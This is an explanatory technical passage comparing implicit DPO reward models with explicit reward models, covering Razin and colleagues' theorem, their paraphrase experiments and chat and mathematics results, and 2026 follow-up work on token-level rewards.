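The score rises if h′ is more closely aligned with the chosen response than with the rejected one. The response's words affect the score only through its representation. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response should usually rise too.

The final layer of an implicit model has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the representation of the text so far gives that token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and there are only four possible answers, each a single token. If the annotator preferred "sure" to "never", a training step raises the logit of "sure", lowers that of "never" by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. Since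 the probabilities must still sum to 1, each log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all four logit changes. If "sure" has a probability of 0.4 and "never" 0.1, and the logit of "sure" rises by 1 unit, that average is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sure" (chosen) | 0.4 | +1 | +0.7 |
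| "certainly" | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| "nope" | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| "never" (rejected) | 0.1 | −1 | −1.3 |

The implicit reward is β times the total change in log-probability since the start of training, so "certainly" loses exactly as much reward as "nope", even though "certainly" means the same as "sure" and "nope" means the opposite.

In longer responses, every token in one response interacts with every token in the other. The change in score is, to a close approximation for small steps,

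η(1 − σ(Δ))β² · (S₁ − S₀)

S₁ is a sum over all pairs of positions, one in the other response and one in the chosen response. Each term is the dot product of the representations of the text before those two positions, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. S₀ is the same sum for the rejected response. If a is the token in the other response and b the token in the training response,

ρ = (1 if a = b, otherwise 0) − q(a) − q′(b) + Σ q(v)q′(v)

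where q gives the next-token probabilities at the position in the training response, q′ gives those at the position in the other response, and the sum runs over all tokens v. If both positions have the probabilities in the table, ρ is 0.54 for "sure" paired with "sure" and −0.46 for "certainly" paired with "sure".

The coefficient is always positive for matching tokens. It tends to be negative for different tokens that are likely in each other's place, as synonyms often are. Raising the score of a chosen response can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase, and lowering the score of a rejected response can raise the scores of its paraphrases.

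### A theorem about unseen tokens

In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model can't generalise at all to responses that weren't in the training data. They assume fixed representations, single-token responses in both training and testing, and training data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly.

Under these assumptions, gradient descent with a small enough learning rate fits both models perfectly to the training data, but the implicit model's ranking accuracy on the test responses stays at exactly 50%. Training never changes the logits of unseen tokens, such as "certainly" and "nope" in the table, so their log-probabilities change by the same amount. The reward gap between them therefore stays at zero, and a tie counts as half correct.

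The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that a particular linear rule ranks correctly. That rule uses the smallest w that gives every training pair a reward gap of at least 1. If the representations are well organised, the rule may rank nearly all the test pairs correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

Real training satisfies few of these assumptions. It changes the hidden representations, and ordinary responses contain many tokens, most of which also occur in the training data. The result also depends on the responses being new. Razin and colleagues cite Im and Li's proof that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as those in training.

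### Paraphrases of "yes" and "no"

To test whether the effect holds when training updates the whole network, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models on prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement. The data contained only four chosen responses, which expressed agreement (such as "A truthful reply is yes"), and four rejected ones, which expressed disagreement (such as "My judgement: no").

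Both kinds of reward model ranked all the original responses correctly, including on new prompts. With paraphrased responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2% because they almost always preferred the response that expressed disagreement. The results were similar with other learning rates and with values of β from 0.005 to 0.1.

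An accuracy near zero is more surprising than the 50% in the theorem, and the choice of paraphrases may explain it. The paraphrased chosen responses all began "My response would be", while two of the four original rejected responses began "My judgement". The first token's probability depends only on the prompt, so lowering the probability of "My" for the rejected responses also lowers it for the paraphrased chosen ones. None of the paraphrased rejected responses began with "My". This explanation would confirm that the implicit model relies on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a much higher accuracy.

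### Chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues then trained six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary preference data. They used either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, with about the same training loss.

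They distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar data. In a token-level shift, the responses have similar content but different wording. For this shift, the UltraFeedback models were tested on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the RewardMATH models were tested on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench. In a domain shift, the subject is new, as when a model trained on chat has to judge mathematics or code. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six language models, three random seeds and all the test sets of each kind.

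| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better under both token-level shifts, and the implicit models did as well or better under both domain shifts. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models rely more on superficial cues in the wording.

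The UltraFeedback results support this conclusion less clearly than the table suggests. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points, to 68.7%, and the implicit models' by 6.7 points, to 57.9%. Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more than the implicit models'. The implicit models were therefore already less accurate before the wording changed, and the change didn't increase their disadvantage. Razin and colleagues respond that the ordinary test set is itself close to a token-level shift, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, but anything else that made implicit models worse at judging chat would produce the same pattern.

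The 47-point gap after training on RewardMATH is much larger, but it comes from a single test set. The explicit models may have reached 98.8% by relying on the formatting that gives away the answer in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, if RewardMATH has the same cue. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the same pairs count as a domain shift, and the implicit models did better on them, with 73.7% against 51.3%. Training on mathematics instead of chat therefore lowered the implicit models' accuracy on these pairs by 22 points. Sensitivity to wording could explain this drop, but the division into token-level and domain shifts doesn't explain why the chat-trained implicit models did so well.

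The implicit models' advantage on code is more consistent. They scored 83.0% against the explicit models' 75.4% after training on chat, and 74.0% against 60.4% after training on mathematics. On the remaining domain shifts, the explicit models were about equal or slightly ahead, although both kinds of RewardMATH model scored close to or below 50% on chat.

Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models have this advantage. Sensitivity to individual tokens may help with code. Correct and faulty programs can have very similar representations, which is the problem NormBT addresses, but the implicit score includes a separate term for each token that differs. This would also help explain why the results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found implicit models worse on nearly all unfamiliar data but left code and reasoning to later work.

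The two studies also disagree about familiar data, where Razin and colleagues found a gap but Lin and colleagues did not. Razin and colleagues used only 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained on them five times. An inductive bias has more influence with few examples, so the gap might shrink with a full-sized dataset. Their test sets had only 200 pairs each, so small differences, such as 64.5% against 61.6% on French translations, are uncertain no matter how many models they averaged over.

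### Other differences between the two models

Besides depending on the specific tokens, the implicit score differs from the explicit one because it uses representations from the middle of the response, which may be misleading because the text isn't finished, and subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both differences with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training an explicit model on the average representation of all the response's tokens and an implicit model without a reference. The pattern of results stayed the same.

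The implicit model also has to change its probabilities a great deal to reach the same loss. A pair with a loss of 0.04 has a reward gap of 3.2. To produce that gap, the difference in log-probability between the two responses has to change by 320 at β = 0.01, the value in the main experiments, compared with 32 at β = 0.1. Values of β above and below 0.01 gave the same pattern, so the size of this change probably doesn't cause the gap between the two models.

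Another comparison suggests that using a probability as a reward isn't the problem. Razin and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which are given the prompt, the response and a question about whether the answer is correct, and score the response by the probability of the token "Yes". These models had a different loss, which treated each response separately, but their results resembled the explicit models'. After training on UltraFeedback, they scored 71.4% on familiar data, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. After training on RewardMATH, they scored 91.8% on the mathematics pairs where implicit models scored 51.5%. A generative model's score comes from the same token for every response, so two paraphrases don't compete for probability.

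Explicit models also gave the two responses in a pair more widely separated scores. Relative to the spread of each model's scores, the gap on familiar UltraFeedback pairs averaged 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that reinforcement learning can slow down when a reward model gives responses similar scores. Razin and colleagues didn't train language models with these reward models, so whether the wider gaps help in practice remains untested.

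### Work on token-level rewards in 2026

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, evaluates an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. Its implicit reward scored 55.4% on average, compared with 61.9% to 70.0% for four explicit reward models of similar size. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the way they compute the reward.

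Developers still have a reason to use implicit rewards. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so they can split the score into a reward for each token or reasoning step without collecting labels for the steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a mismatch between how these rewards are trained and how they are used in reasoning, because training fits the score of a whole response to a label for the final answer, but developers then apply the score to unfinished responses. The paper proposes prefix-value learning instead.

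The tokens that contribute most to the score also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared the size of each token's implicit reward at different stages with its size at the end of training. The rankings moved closer to the final one over time, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier stages overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. The method learns how much credit to give each token as training proceeds.

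Two other methods change which tokens influence DPO training. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that a small set of very common tokens dominates the gradient. It leaves these tokens out of the score but keeps them in the text the model reads, and it reports better results on several alignment benchmarks for a Qwen and a Llama model. *GAW-PO* (2026) weights tokens, starting from the idea that DPO also penalises the correct parts of rejected responses. Ordinary DPO performed best at a β of about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply at lower values, while the weighted version kept improving as β fell.

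The reported gains of these two methods are in the quality of the language model, not in how well its implicit reward ranks paraphrases. The methods won't necessarily improve that ranking, because the score is still a sum over the response's own tokens. Masking common words, for example, leaves "sure" and "certainly" competing for probability if neither is common enough to mask. Running the paraphrase tests on models trained with token weights would show whether the weights reduce the problem Razin and colleagues describe.
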